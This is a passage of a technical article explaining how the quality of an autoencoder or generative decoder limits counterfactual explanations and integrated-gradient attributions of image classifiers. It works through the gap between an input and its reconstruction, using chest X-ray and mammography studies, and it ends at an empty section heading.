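# How decoder quality limits explanations that work through generative models

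## How an explanation comes to depend on a decoder

Neural networks can classify photographs, interpret X-rays and predict disease from genes, often accurately, but their outputs don't explain why an input received a particular answer. Explainable AI is the field that tries to provide these reasons, often through attribution maps or counterfactual explanations. An attribution map scores each pixel, or other input feature, by how much it contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that alters the prediction. For example, a radiologist might look at a patient's chest X-ray redrawn with a smaller heart, on which the classifier no longer predicts an enlarged one.

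Some explanations of a neural network require redrawing its input image, such as an X-ray. Since about 2018, researchers have often done this with a generative model, a second neural network that produces realistic images. The explanation then uses the second network's images to describe the first, so its quality depends on both networks.

### Encoders, decoders and latent codes

Write f for the explained model, the network whose output needs explaining, and x for an input. An encoder E turns x into a shorter list of numbers z = E(x), the latent code. A decoder D turns a latent code back into an input. Running both without changing the code gives the reconstruction, x̂ = D(E(x)). An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder that train together, so that x̂ comes out close to x across a large set of examples. (Sparse autoencoders apply a similar arrangement to the internal activations of language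 models.)

A code can be much smaller than the image it represents. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) represent each 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit (784 values) with a code of 64 numbers. A decoder cannot produce every possible 784-pixel image from 64 numbers. The decoder range is the set of all images it can produce from any code.

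Three types of generative model recur in this work. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder maps each input to a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Training pulls these distributions towards one standard distribution, usually a Gaussian, so that codes the encoder never produced still decode to something sensible. VAE reconstructions tend to be blurry. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this blur by adding a training term for perceptual detail.

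A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its decoder, the generator, against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The standard design has no encoder, so using a GAN to explain a classifier's output on a given photograph first requires finding a latent code from which the generator reproduces that photograph. This task is called GAN inversion, and Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) survey it in *GAN Inversion*. Some researchers train a separate encoder to find the code, while others search for the best code separately for each image.

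A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image in many small steps, and generates new images by starting from pure noise. Ordinary diffusion models work on the full-size image, while latent diffusion models work on the short codes of an autoencoder and then decode the result. Counterfactual work first used GANs and VAEs, but diffusion models have since become the standard, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026). *FiRe* (2026) attributes their rise to strong image priors, meaning the regularities of ordinary images that the models learn in training.

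### Why explainers do not simply change the pixels

The obvious way to make a counterfactual uses no generative model. The gradient ∂f(x)/∂x gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each pixel, so every pixel can be nudged in the direction that raises the output. To a first approximation, moving each pixel by a tiny amount ε changes the output by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has roughly 200,000 values, so the output can change a lot even when ε is too small for a person to see. An image altered this way so that the prediction flips but the picture looks the same is called an adversarial example.

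Counterfactuals and adversarial examples both alter an input to change an output, so they are hard to tell apart by definition alone. In *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues distinguish them by requiring a counterfactual to make a change that people can perceive and interpret.

Editing the latent code can produce such changes, because altering one number in it changes many pixels together, in a combination that the decoder learned from its training images. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, say that they want "the exact opposite of an adversarial attack", and they rely on a fixed decoder to stop isolated pixels from changing. The usual justification is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real images lie on or near a thin, curved surface (the data manifold) in the space of possible pixel arrays.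 If the decoder's range matched that surface, every latent step would produce a realistic image. Goldwasser and Hooker state that gradient steps follow the surface only if the latent space represents it well.

Even where the condition holds, a decoder that cannot draw the invisible change in an adversarial example leaves a true fact about f out of the explanation, because f really does respond to that change. In return, the explanation is a picture that a person can read.

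### Latent shift

Cohen and colleagues designed their method, latent shift, to be about as simple as a decoder-based explanation can be. It needs a classifier and an autoencoder, and the only requirement is that both be differentiable. The two can be trained separately, so the method can use an existing classifier. For their chest X-ray experiments, they trained an autoencoder with a code of 4,608 numbers on four X-ray datasets.

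The procedure starts by encoding the image, z = E(x). The next step is to decode z, run the classifier on the result, and compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the code. Adding a multiple λ of this gradient to the code, and decoding again, gives the changed image:

z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z,  x_λ = D(z_λ)

A positive λ should exaggerate the features that raised the prediction, and a negative λ should remove them. Cohen and colleagues search for a range of λ that lowers the prediction by 30% at one end and raises it by 5% at the other, then combine the decoded images into a short video. They can also reduce the images to a single attribution map by taking, at each pixel, the largest difference between any decoded image x_λ and the unshifted reconstruction x̂.

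Every step after the encoding depends on the decoder. By the chain rule, ∂f(D(z))/∂z combines the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel with each pixel's sensitivity to the code, which is determined by the decoder alone. Two decoders can therefore give different directions of change for the same classifier and the same X-ray. The procedure also computes the classifier's gradient at x̂ and uses x̂ as the point of comparison for the attribution map. It uses the original X-ray only in its first line.

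Goldwasser and Hooker's method, Counterfactual Attacks, depends on the decoder in the same way as latent shift. It differs mainly in recomputing the gradient after each small step, so its path through latent space can bend, whereas latent shift follows a straight line. It stops once the prediction reaches a chosen target.

### Attribution along a decoded path

Attribution maps can also come to depend on a decoder in another way, which starts from integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed this method to fix a defect of plain gradients. Its example is a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a map based on plain gradients would give the input no credit, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at x = 0.

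Integrated gradients instead compares the input with a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, often a black image. It adds up gradients along the straight line from b to x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is ½ and the input receives 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions of all features sum to f(x) − f(b), so the map accounts for the full difference between the two outputs. This property is called completeness.

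A straight line between a black image and a photograph passes through dimmed copies of the photograph, which may resemble nothing in the classifier's training data. Gradients there can be erratic, and the sum includes them. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that any smooth path γ(t) from baseline to input yields a complete attribution:

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂γ_i(t) · dγ_i(t)/dt dt

So one can choose a path z(t) through latent space and set γ(t) = D(z(t)), which replaces the dimmed photographs with decoded images. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020) used straight lines in an autoencoder's latent space to explain predictions about how cells splice RNA. Zaher and colleagues used geodesics, the latent paths along which the decoded image changes least in total. Decoding a latent path guarantees only that the intermediate points remain in the decoder range, although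 *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) states that it keeps them on the data distribution.

Completeness still holds after the substitution, but if the path ends at the code E(x), the attributions sum to the difference in output between x̂ and the decoded baseline, and the output for x itself does not enter the sum. *medXGAN* (2022) introduced a version for medical images called latent integrated gradients. Its GAN's code has one part for anatomy and another for disease, and the path runs from a generated healthy image to a generated diseased one. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) objects that every image on that path is synthetic and that the patient's actual scan takes no part in the attribution.

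Zaher and colleagues dealt with the endpoints by training the classifier on VAE reconstructions of their pet and flower datasets. The VAE could not reproduce the plain black and white images that serve as baselines, so they added such images to its training data. They evaluated their method with infidelity, a standard measure that compares the change in output an attribution map implies with the change that actually occurs. On the pets, it scored 1.86, against 7.65 for ordinary integrated gradients. This large improvement was for a classifier trained on the decoder's own images, so it may not carry over to an existing classifier trained on real photographs.

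An explanation can sometimes do without the decoder. In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) write that when a path is built with a generative model, the model's "quality bounds the result". They instead route their path through the genotypes of real people in the training data. Between one person and the next, the path still crosses combinations that nobody carries, but for shorter stretches.

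### Estimating the effect of a concept

A third use of decoders is to measure how a whole concept, such as the presence of a car, affects a classifier, instead of explaining its output for a single image. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines this effect as the classifier's average output when the concept is set to present, minus its average output when the concept is set to absent, with everything else unchanged. This definition guards against mistaking correlation for influence. In the paper's test case, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green, and a network trained to tell horizontal from vertical learned to ignore colour. The true effect of colour was zero, but a correlation-based method gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

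Recolouring a bar is easy, but nobody can remove the cars from every street photograph and leave the rest unchanged, so Goyal and colleagues trained a VAE that takes the concept as an extra input. They decode the same latent code twice, with the concept on and off, and average the difference in the classifier's output. They warn that the VAE may itself have learned the correlations in its data and generate cars when it should generate only bicycles. The estimated effect of bicycles would then include an effect that is due to cars.

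### Trained for one dataset, or taken off the shelf

All the decoders described so far were trained on data similar to the data they help explain. Training one takes effort. Goldwasser and Hooker's GAN for celebrity faces took three days on four graphics processors, even though they started from a network others had already trained on faces. An explainer can instead use a foundation model, a large generative model trained on a broad range of data, without training it further.

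*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, March 2026) presents a method of this type. For faces it uses Stable Diffusion 3, a general image generator, and for slides of lymph node tissue it uses PathLDM, a latent diffusion model for histopathology. Neither model is retrained. The method encodes the image, steers the denoising process with gradients from a classifier and a penalty for moving away from the original code, and restricts the edits to a small region. It works at resolutions up to 1024 by 1024 pixels.

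SCE-LITE-HQ had mixed results against SCE, a related method that trains a diffusion model for each dataset. On the paper's fidelity measure, SCE scored higher for blond hair (100% to 86.7%) and tissue slides (95.3% to 75.8%), while SCE-LITE-HQ scored higher for smiles (100% to 92.1%). Retraining the tissue classifier using SCE-LITE-HQ's counterfactuals removed 47.9% of the classifier's errors, against 22.2% with SCE's. An untuned generator can evidently produce useful explanations, but it is less clear how far this extends to fields without a model like PathLDM, which had already specialised in tissue images.

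### Faithfulness and plausibility

Judging such results requires separating faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the explained model computes. An adversarial example can be faithful in this sense and still be useless to a reader. Plausibility is how realistic the explanation's images look, whatever the model computes. (Kirilenko and colleagues use the word slightly more broadly, for changes that are meaningful to users.) A good generator produces realistic faces for any classifier, so a plausible counterfactual face can still misrepresent the classifier being explained.

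In SCE-LITE-HQ, Zeid and Bender train a smoother surrogate to imitate the classifier f and follow the surrogate's gradients, because f's own gradients tend to produce adversarial artefacts. They measure fidelity as the share of successful flips of f that also flip a smoothed surrogate. On the blond-hair task, switching from f's gradients to the surrogate's raised fidelity from 44.4% to 86.7%. Some of that gain must reflect the choice of measure, which rewards agreement with a surrogate of the same kind. If f relies on a fragile feature that the surrogate lacks, a counterfactual that exposes the feature counts as a failure.

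Human readers are not a reliable check either. Cohen and colleagues showed two radiologists 240 X-ray predictions, half of them false positives, explained with latent shift and with older attribution maps. Latent shift raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale but did not lower their confidence in wrong ones.

Cohen and colleagues also name the limit of their own method: if the decoder is not expressive enough, it cannot correctly represent the features that the classifier uses. They had tuned their autoencoder to the diseases they studied and expected it to represent others less well. Even on those diseases, reconstruction alone lowered the classifiers' predictions, by 0.12 on average for images with a positive label. The warning raises four questions about any explanation that passes through a decoder:

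- What does reconstruction lose before anyone has changed the code?
- Which features of the explained model can no latent code show?
- Which changes in the picture come from the decoder and its training data, and not from the explained model?
- What happens when the images come from a hospital, a camera or a field of science that the decoder's training data did not cover?

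## The gap between an input and its reconstruction

A decoder can distort an explanation before anyone edits a latent code, because the reconstruction x̂ = D(E(x)) differs from the input x. Reconstruction error is a distance between the two images, most simply ‖x − x̂‖, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The prediction gap, f(x) − f(x̂), is the difference between the explained model's outputs on the two images. Autoencoders are trained to reduce reconstruction error, but an explanation built from x̂ explains f(x̂), which differs from f(x) by the prediction gap.

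### Why a small error does not guarantee a small gap

The model f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ outputs 4 for the input (1, 1). A decoder that can reproduce only x₁ reconstructs this input as (1, 0). The reconstruction error is 1, and the model's output falls to 1, so the prediction gap is 3. A decoder that can reproduce only x₂ returns (0, 1), which has the same reconstruction error but a prediction gap of only 1. A third decoder returns (−2, 2). Its reconstruction error is much larger, about 3.2, but its prediction gap is zero because the change in x₁ lowers the output by 3 and the change in x₂ raises it by 3.

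The effect of a decoder's errors on an image classifier's output depends on whether the errors line up with the classifier's gradient. Suppose the output is equally sensitive to all of the roughly 197,000 values in a 256-by-256 colour image, and the decoder gets each one wrong by the same tiny amount. The reconstruction error is then the same size whether each value is too high or too low. If every error pushes the output the same way, the effects add up in full. If the errors go up and down at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 440 times smaller (the square root of 197,000).

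An inequality does connect the two quantities. The Lipschitz constant L of a model is the smallest number for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ holds for every pair of inputs. Roughly, it is the model's steepest slope anywhere. Putting the reconstruction in place of y gives

|f(x) − f(x̂)| ≤ L‖x − x̂‖

The bound always holds, but it is usually too loose to help. Adversarial examples are evidence that L is large for ordinary networks. Suppose that changing every value in the image by 1/255 of its range, which nobody would notice, raises a predicted probability by 0.9. That change has a length of about 1.7, so L is at least 0.52. A decoder with a typical error of 5% per value has a reconstruction error of about 22. The bound then allows the probability to change by 11 or more, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 1.

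Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measured how loose the bound is in a favourable case. Their autoencoders reconstruct the internal activations of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, instead of its input images. The activations come from close to the output, where the remaining computation is linear and L can be calculated exactly from the weights. Across five types of autoencoder, the average gap was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer, and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that have little effect on the final layer's output. For a deeper stack of layers, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but it may be far too high, so a bound on pixels is likely to be looser still.

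The same experiments give some evidence about whether the encoder or the decoder causes the gap. Kůr and colleagues replaced the original decoder and final layer with new readouts, trained to predict the classifier's outputs from the codes. The new readouts removed at most about 9% of the error. Judging by these readouts, most of the missing information was already absent from the code, so a better decoder could not have recovered it.

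### Path attributions that add up to the wrong total

Path attribution promises completeness, so the scores should sum to f(x) − f(b) for a baseline b. A decoded path γ(t), however, starts at the reconstructed baseline, b̂ = D(E(b)), and ends at x̂. By the chain rule, the features' contributions at each point on the path sum to the rate of change of the output, and adding them up along the path gives

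Σᵢ Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ ∂f(γ(t))/∂γᵢ(t) · dγᵢ(t)/dt dt = ∫₀¹ df(γ(t))/dt dt = f(x̂) − f(b̂)

Subtracting this from the promised total and rearranging gives the shortfall:

[f(x) − f(b)] − [f(x̂) − f(b̂)] = [f(x) − f(x̂)] − [f(b) − f(b̂)]

The shortfall is therefore the prediction gap at the input minus the prediction gap at the baseline.

In the two-feature example, the decoder that reproduces only x₁ also reproduces the baseline (0, 0) exactly, so the decoded path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Along this path, x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and gets a score of 1, while x₂ stays at 0 and gets a score of 0. The scores sum to 1, but the output for the real input is 4. Ordinary integrated gradients would have given 1 to x₁ and the other 3 to x₂. A map that shows only the relative importance of features would present x₁ as the whole explanation, with no sign that anything was missing.

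The same decoder can break another standard requirement for path methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that if an input and its baseline differ in exactly one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The input (0, 1) differs from the baseline (0, 0) only in x₂, and its output is 3. The decoder reconstructs both as (0, 0), so the path is a single point and every score is zero.

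The scores can also add up to the correct total when the reconstructions are poor, because the gaps at the input and the baseline can cancel. For example, the model could have a third feature, so that f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃, while the decoder still draws only x₁. The outputs are 4 for the input (1, 1, 0) and 3 for the baseline (0, 0, 1). The decoded path gives x₁ a score of 1 and the other features 0, which sums to the correct difference. Integrated gradients would give 1, 3 and −3, so the decoded path misses the two largest contributions.

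Zaher and colleagues write that their geodesic method, like any path method, satisfies completeness. This holds for the path's decoded endpoints, but it holds for the original images only if the prediction gaps at the two endpoints cancel or are both zero. Changing the rule for dividing credit does not fix this. Kůr and colleagues show that scores that account perfectly for the output on a reconstruction still miss the original output by the whole prediction gap.

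### How large the gap was on chest X-rays

Cohen and colleagues measured the prediction gap for their autoencoder and three chest X-ray classifiers. They ran each classifier on original images and then on the autoencoder's reconstructions of them, made without any latent shift. Each comparison covered one classifier, one disease and 500 images, either all labelled positive for the disease or all labelled negative. Predictions dropped by an average of 0.04 for negative images and 0.12 for positive ones.

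The size of the drop varied widely with the classifier. For enlarged hearts, the mean prediction on positive images fell from 0.60 to 0.57 with a classifier trained on a single hospital dataset, and from 0.70 to 0.50 with one from the group JF Healthcare. Both comparisons used the same autoencoder and disease, though differences between the samples of images may explain part of the variation. The JF Healthcare classifier also had the largest drop, 0.22, for effusion (fluid around the lungs).

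These drops are large enough to change decisions. The classifiers were calibrated so that 0.5 separates positive from negative predictions. In 8 of the 14 comparisons on positive images, the mean prediction fell from above 0.5 to below it. Across all 14, it fell from 0.56 to 0.44, or by more than a fifth. Latent shift then edits the code until the prediction has dropped by 30%, so the unintended change from reconstruction is not small compared with the intended one.

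On negative images, the JF Healthcare classifier behaved the other way round, and its predictions rose for all three diseases.

| Disease (JF Healthcare classifier) | Positive images: original → reconstruction | Negative images: original → reconstruction | Difference between the groups: original → reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.47 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.34 | 0.17 → 0.02 |
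| Enlarged heart | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.41 → 0.14 |
| Effusion | 0.54 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.36 → 0.10 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder removes some features that cause high predictions. This would explain why some predictions fell after reconstruction, but not why others rose. On average, reconstruction brought the predictions for sick and healthy patients closer together, and for atelectasis almost no difference remained. Explanations that start from these reconstructions therefore use images on which the classifier has lost most of its ability to tell the two groups apart.

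All these figures are averages of signed differences, so a rise on one X-ray offsets a drop on another. The typical gap for a single patient is at least as large as these averages and could be much larger.

### Comparing an original with a decoded counterfactual

The prediction gap also enters estimates of how much a concept affects a classifier. Besides the estimate that compares two decoded images, Goyal and colleagues proposed a second one for explaining particular images. It encodes a real image x, switches the concept, decodes the result to get a counterfactual x_c, and compares the output for x_c with the output for x itself. For an image that has the concept, the second estimate splits into two parts:

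f(x) − f(x_c) = [f(x) − f(x̂)] + [f(x̂) − f(x_c)]

The first bracket is the prediction gap, which is not caused by changing the concept. The second is the change between two decoded images. For an image without the concept, the subtraction is reversed, so the gap has the opposite sign. In a balanced average, the gap would cancel if it were the same for every image, but not if it depended on the concept.

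Goyal and colleagues tested both estimates on datasets where they could edit the images directly and so knew the true effect. One contains coloured bars, another contains bathroom and shower scenes with an object pasted in, and a third contains coloured digits.

| Test | Known effect | Both images decoded | Original against decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars: 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars red | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
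| Bars: 99% of horizontal and 50% of vertical bars red | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Scenes: object in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |
| Scenes: object in 99% of bathrooms and 50% of showers | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 |
| Digits: strongest link between digit and colour | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 |

Comparing two decoded images gave an estimate close to the known effect in every test. Comparing an original with a decoded image recovered about half the effect in two of these tests and about a tenth in the second bar test, but showed no such shortfall on the digits. Goyal and colleagues do not give a cause. The prediction gap may be responsible, or the code of a real image may still carry traces of the original concept, such as the bar's colour, so that switching the concept changes the picture too little. Running the classifier on the plain reconstructions would help to decide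 between these explanations, because it would measure the prediction gap directly.

A fourth test measured the effect of blond hair on a classifier that labels celebrity photographs as men or women. The true effect is unknown, so Goyal and colleagues used StarGAN, a generator that can change hair colour realistically, to calculate a reference value. With the most biased training data, the reference effect was 0.523. Comparing originals with decoded images gave 0.513, closer than the 0.585 from comparing two decoded images. However, the reference also compares original photographs with generated ones, so it may contain a prediction gap of its own, which makes the agreement weak evidence that the 0.513 estimate is right.

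### Baselines that the decoder cannot draw

The gap at the baseline can matter as much as the gap at the input. The usual black or white baseline doesn't resemble photographs, so a decoder trained on them may reconstruct it badly. If the decoder turns a black image into a brown blur, the path starts from an image that may already contain evidence for a dog. The scores then leave out whatever that evidence contributed.

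Zaher and colleagues attribute their VAE's trouble with such baselines to the approximations and noise in VAEs. They added black images and white images to its training data, which should narrow the gap for those two baselines but may not for others. One example is a blurred copy of the photograph, which some researchers prefer because a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels. Each new baseline therefore needs its own check of f(b) − f(b̂).

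Using a baseline produced by the decoder avoids the problem. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) do this in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* to find the pixels that make a classifier's prediction uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, H(x) = −Σ f_c(x) log f_c(x), summed over the classes c. Entropy is zero when the classifier assigns a probability of 1 to one class. For each image, they search a VAE's latent space for a code whose decoded image resembles the original and receives the same class, but with almost no uncertainty. The path starts at that decoded image, so there is no gap at the baseline. The drawback is that the baseline no longer represents the absence of any signal, because it is a particular image that depends on the decoder.

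### Explaining the reconstruction instead

One response to the remaining gap at the input is to explain the reconstruction, x̂, instead of the input. Latent shift does this when it measures its attribution map from x̂. A decoded path that ends at x̂ then explains f(x̂) in full.

The reconstruction x̂ is a different input from x. In the two-feature example, the explanation is correct for (1, 0), which scores 1, but the question was about (1, 1), which scores 4. For effusion, the JF Healthcare classifier gave positive X-rays a mean score of 0.54 and their reconstructions a mean score of 0.32. A radiologist who asks why the classifier flagged an X-ray could therefore receive an explanation of an image that the classifier would not have flagged. Even when reconstruction leaves the prediction unchanged, it may change the attribution map.

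This response is fully justified only when every image passes through the autoencoder before it reaches the classifier, because the output on the reconstruction is then the system's real output. Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on reconstructions, so those classifiers would meet this condition if they were also used on reconstructions. In other cases, the explanation should come with both f(x) and f(x̂), so that the reader can judge how far it applies to the original. This requires one extra run of the classifier.

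### Adding a straight segment back to the input

Perez and colleagues propose a way to keep the original input. They first reduce the reconstruction error by searching for the code whose decoded image is closest to x, starting from the encoder's output. They then extend the decoded path with a straight segment from x̂ to x. The segment adds (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) times the average gradient along it to feature i's attribution, which is ordinary integrated gradients with the reconstruction as the baseline.

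The segment from x̂ to x restores the total. The decoded part of the path contributes f(x̂) − f(b̂) and the segment contributes f(x) − f(x̂), which add up to f(x) − f(b̂). In the two-feature example, the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1) attributes the missing 3 units to x₂. Niwarthana and colleagues prove the general result for paths with any number of segments, provided that each segment begins where the previous one ended. A path from a fixed baseline b, such as a black image, therefore also needs a segment from b to b̂.

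However, every point on the segment after x̂ is a blend of the reconstruction and the original. In general, no latent code can produce such a blend, and the decoder was meant to keep the path away from these images. The segment also accounts for exactly the part of the output that the decoder missed. If a baseline scored close to zero, that part would be about two-fifths of the total in the average effusion case above (0.22 of 0.54). Only pixels that the decoder got wrong can receive scores from this segment, and those scores depend on gradients at images that neither the decoder nor a camera would produce.

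The reconstruction x̂ resembles x far more closely than a black image does, so the blends along the segment from x̂ to x may look almost natural. Perez and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They compared decoded paths with straight lines from the same kind of decoded baseline to the original, and tested each by blurring the pixels it ranked highest. On images of clothing, blurring 5% of an image's information content removed 43% of the uncertainty with the straight line and 39% with the decoded path. For a classifier of smiles in celebrity photographs, the figures were 18% with the straight line and 32% with the decoded path. Short straight lines thus seem safe for simple grey images and less so for faces. The segment from x̂ to x should be shorter than the lines in this test, so the harm may also be smaller.

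Perez and colleagues say that the scores and entropies of reconstructions did not differ significantly from those of the originals in their experiments. The formula and algorithm in their paper omit the segment. Omitting it is reasonable where the gap is small, but the X-ray results show that the gap can be large on other data.

A newer approach starts from the original image, so it needs no separate reconstruction. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, use a flow model, which learns a velocity for every point in image space and gradually turns random noise into realistic images. They run the flow backwards from x to find a matching noise image, then forwards to trace the path. A flow does not compress the image, so in exact arithmetic the path would return to x. In practice it can miss slightly, and the algorithm replaces the last point with x, which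 amounts to adding a very short segment.

Zhang and colleagues still found that their scores missed the correct total by 19.3% with 10 steps along the path, 5.3% with 50 and 1.3% with 200. This error comes from approximating an integral with a finite number of steps, so adding steps reduces it, but that would not reduce a prediction gap. The flow's intermediate images are partly noise, so the classifier's gradients again come from images unlike its training data.

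## Image similarity, preserved decisions and preserved explanations

Papers on decoders often report the "fidelity" of a reconstruction, but the word can mean several things. It can mean image similarity, where the reconstruction looks like the original. It can also mean decision preservation, where the model being explained makes the same prediction for both images, or explanation preservation, where an attribution map for the reconstruction matches the map for the original.

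A decoder can achieve image similarity, a preserved decision or a preserved explanation without achieving all three. For example, the model f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 for the input (1, 0.9), and its gradient gives all the credit to x₁. If a decoder returns (0.9, 1), the output is still 1, so the prediction gap is zero, but all the credit moves to x₂. A medical classifier could behave similarly when a scan shows two signs of the same disease, either of which is enough for a diagnosis. A decoder can also preserve the explanation but change the decision. If a model classifies by whether x₁ exceeds 0.5, a decoder that turns 0.51 into 0.49 changes the decision, although the model relies on x₁ in both cases.

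### Measuring whether two images look alike

The structural similarity index measure (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in two images. For windows 1 and 2,

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

Here μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² is its variance (a measure of contrast), and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows have the same pattern. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. A reconstruction that kept the brightness and pattern of every window but halved the contrast would score about 0.8.

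Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) is a distance despite its name, so lower values mean more similar images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed it because pixel distances can disagree badly with human judgment. Blurring a photograph, for instance, changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. LPIPS runs both images through a network trained for another task, such as classifying photographs, and compares the activations inside it:

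LPIPS(x, x̂) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) · Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (a_l,hw − â_l,hw)‖²

At each position (h, w) in layer l, a and â are the activations for the original and the reconstruction, scaled to length 1. The vector w_l weights each channel separately. The formula averages the squared differences over the layer's H_l × W_l positions and sums these averages across layers.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues fitted the weights to the choices of online workers, who saw a patch of a photograph and picked the closer of two distorted versions. Across six test sets, the workers' judgments were 73.9% consistent with one another. Even without fitted weights, three standard networks matched those judgments 67% to 69% of the time, while SSIM and plain pixel distance each matched them about 63% of the time. The patches were 64 by 64 pixels, came from ordinary photographs, and took about three seconds each to judge. A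 low LPIPS score on a medical scan therefore does not guarantee that a radiologist, or a classifier, would find the same disease in the reconstruction.

### Measuring whether a classifier still separates two groups

Studies of medical classifiers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For a classifier of breast lesions, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 means that every malignant lesion scores higher than every benign one, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

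The AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, not on any threshold, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains. Suppose two benign lesions score 0.2 and 0.45 and two malignant ones score 0.55 and 0.9. If reconstruction lowers every score by 0.1, the AUC remains 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier calls one malignant lesion benign.

### A test on mammograms

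In *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, Bertrand and Cardei (2026) measured image similarity, decision preservation and explanation preservation in one experiment. They used 3,550 crops of breast lesions from CBIS-DDSM, a public mammography dataset, and kept 520 for testing. They trained three ResNet-50 classifiers. One separates masses from calcifications (deposits of calcium), another labels masses as benign or malignant, and the third does the same for calcifications. All three stayed frozen during the tests, so any change in their outputs had to come from the images.

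The lesion-type classifier was right on 91.5% of test crops, and the mass classifier had an AUC of 0.802. The calcification classifier was weaker, with an AUC of 0.674 and an accuracy of 56.2%, which is worse than the 63% it would have scored by calling every calcification benign. Bertrand and Cardei therefore treat the results for masses as their main evidence.

The study compared three reconstructors. The VAE-GAN combines a VAE with the training method of a GAN. The VQ-VAE-GAN has the same design but builds its code from a fixed set of 512 learned vectors. The third is a diffusion model used with SDEdit, which adds noise to an image and then uses the model to remove it. A strength setting controls how much noise is added and therefore how much of the image the model redraws. The main comparison used a strength of 0.5.

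The two autoencoders produced near copies, with an SSIM of 0.98 to 0.99, while the diffusion model's SSIM was 0.41. The probability shift in the table below is the average absolute change in the predicted probability.

| Task | Reconstructor | LPIPS | Same prediction | AUC change (95% interval) | Probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or calcification | VAE-GAN | 0.029 | 97.5% | −0.002 (−0.005 to +0.002) | 0.030 |
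| | VQ-VAE-GAN | 0.062 | 96.5% | −0.007 (−0.012 to −0.002) | 0.046 |
| | Diffusion | 0.584 | 69.2% | −0.105 (−0.136 to −0.074) | 0.304 |
| Benign or malignant, all lesions | VAE-GAN | 0.029 | 88.8% | +0.004 (−0.017 to +0.026) | 0.076 |
| | VQ-VAE-GAN | 0.062 | 86.5% | −0.001 (−0.025 to +0.022) | 0.082 |
| | Diffusion | 0.584 | 60.4% | −0.253 (−0.307 to −0.202) | 0.218 |
| Benign or malignant, masses | VAE-GAN | 0.030 | 87.5% | −0.005 (−0.035 to +0.023) | 0.098 |
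| | VQ-VAE-GAN | 0.047 | 83.8% | +0.001 (−0.032 to +0.033) | 0.103 |
| | Diffusion | 0.634 | 53.5% | −0.341 (−0.422 to −0.261) | 0.239 |
| Benign or malignant, calcifications | VAE-GAN | 0.028 | 90.4% | −0.004 (−0.032 to +0.024) | 0.052 |
| | VQ-VAE-GAN | 0.078 | 89.6% | −0.001 (−0.033 to +0.033) | 0.058 |
| | Diffusion | 0.530 | 67.9% | −0.158 (−0.243 to −0.074) | 0.194 |

### Unchanged averages and changed diagnoses

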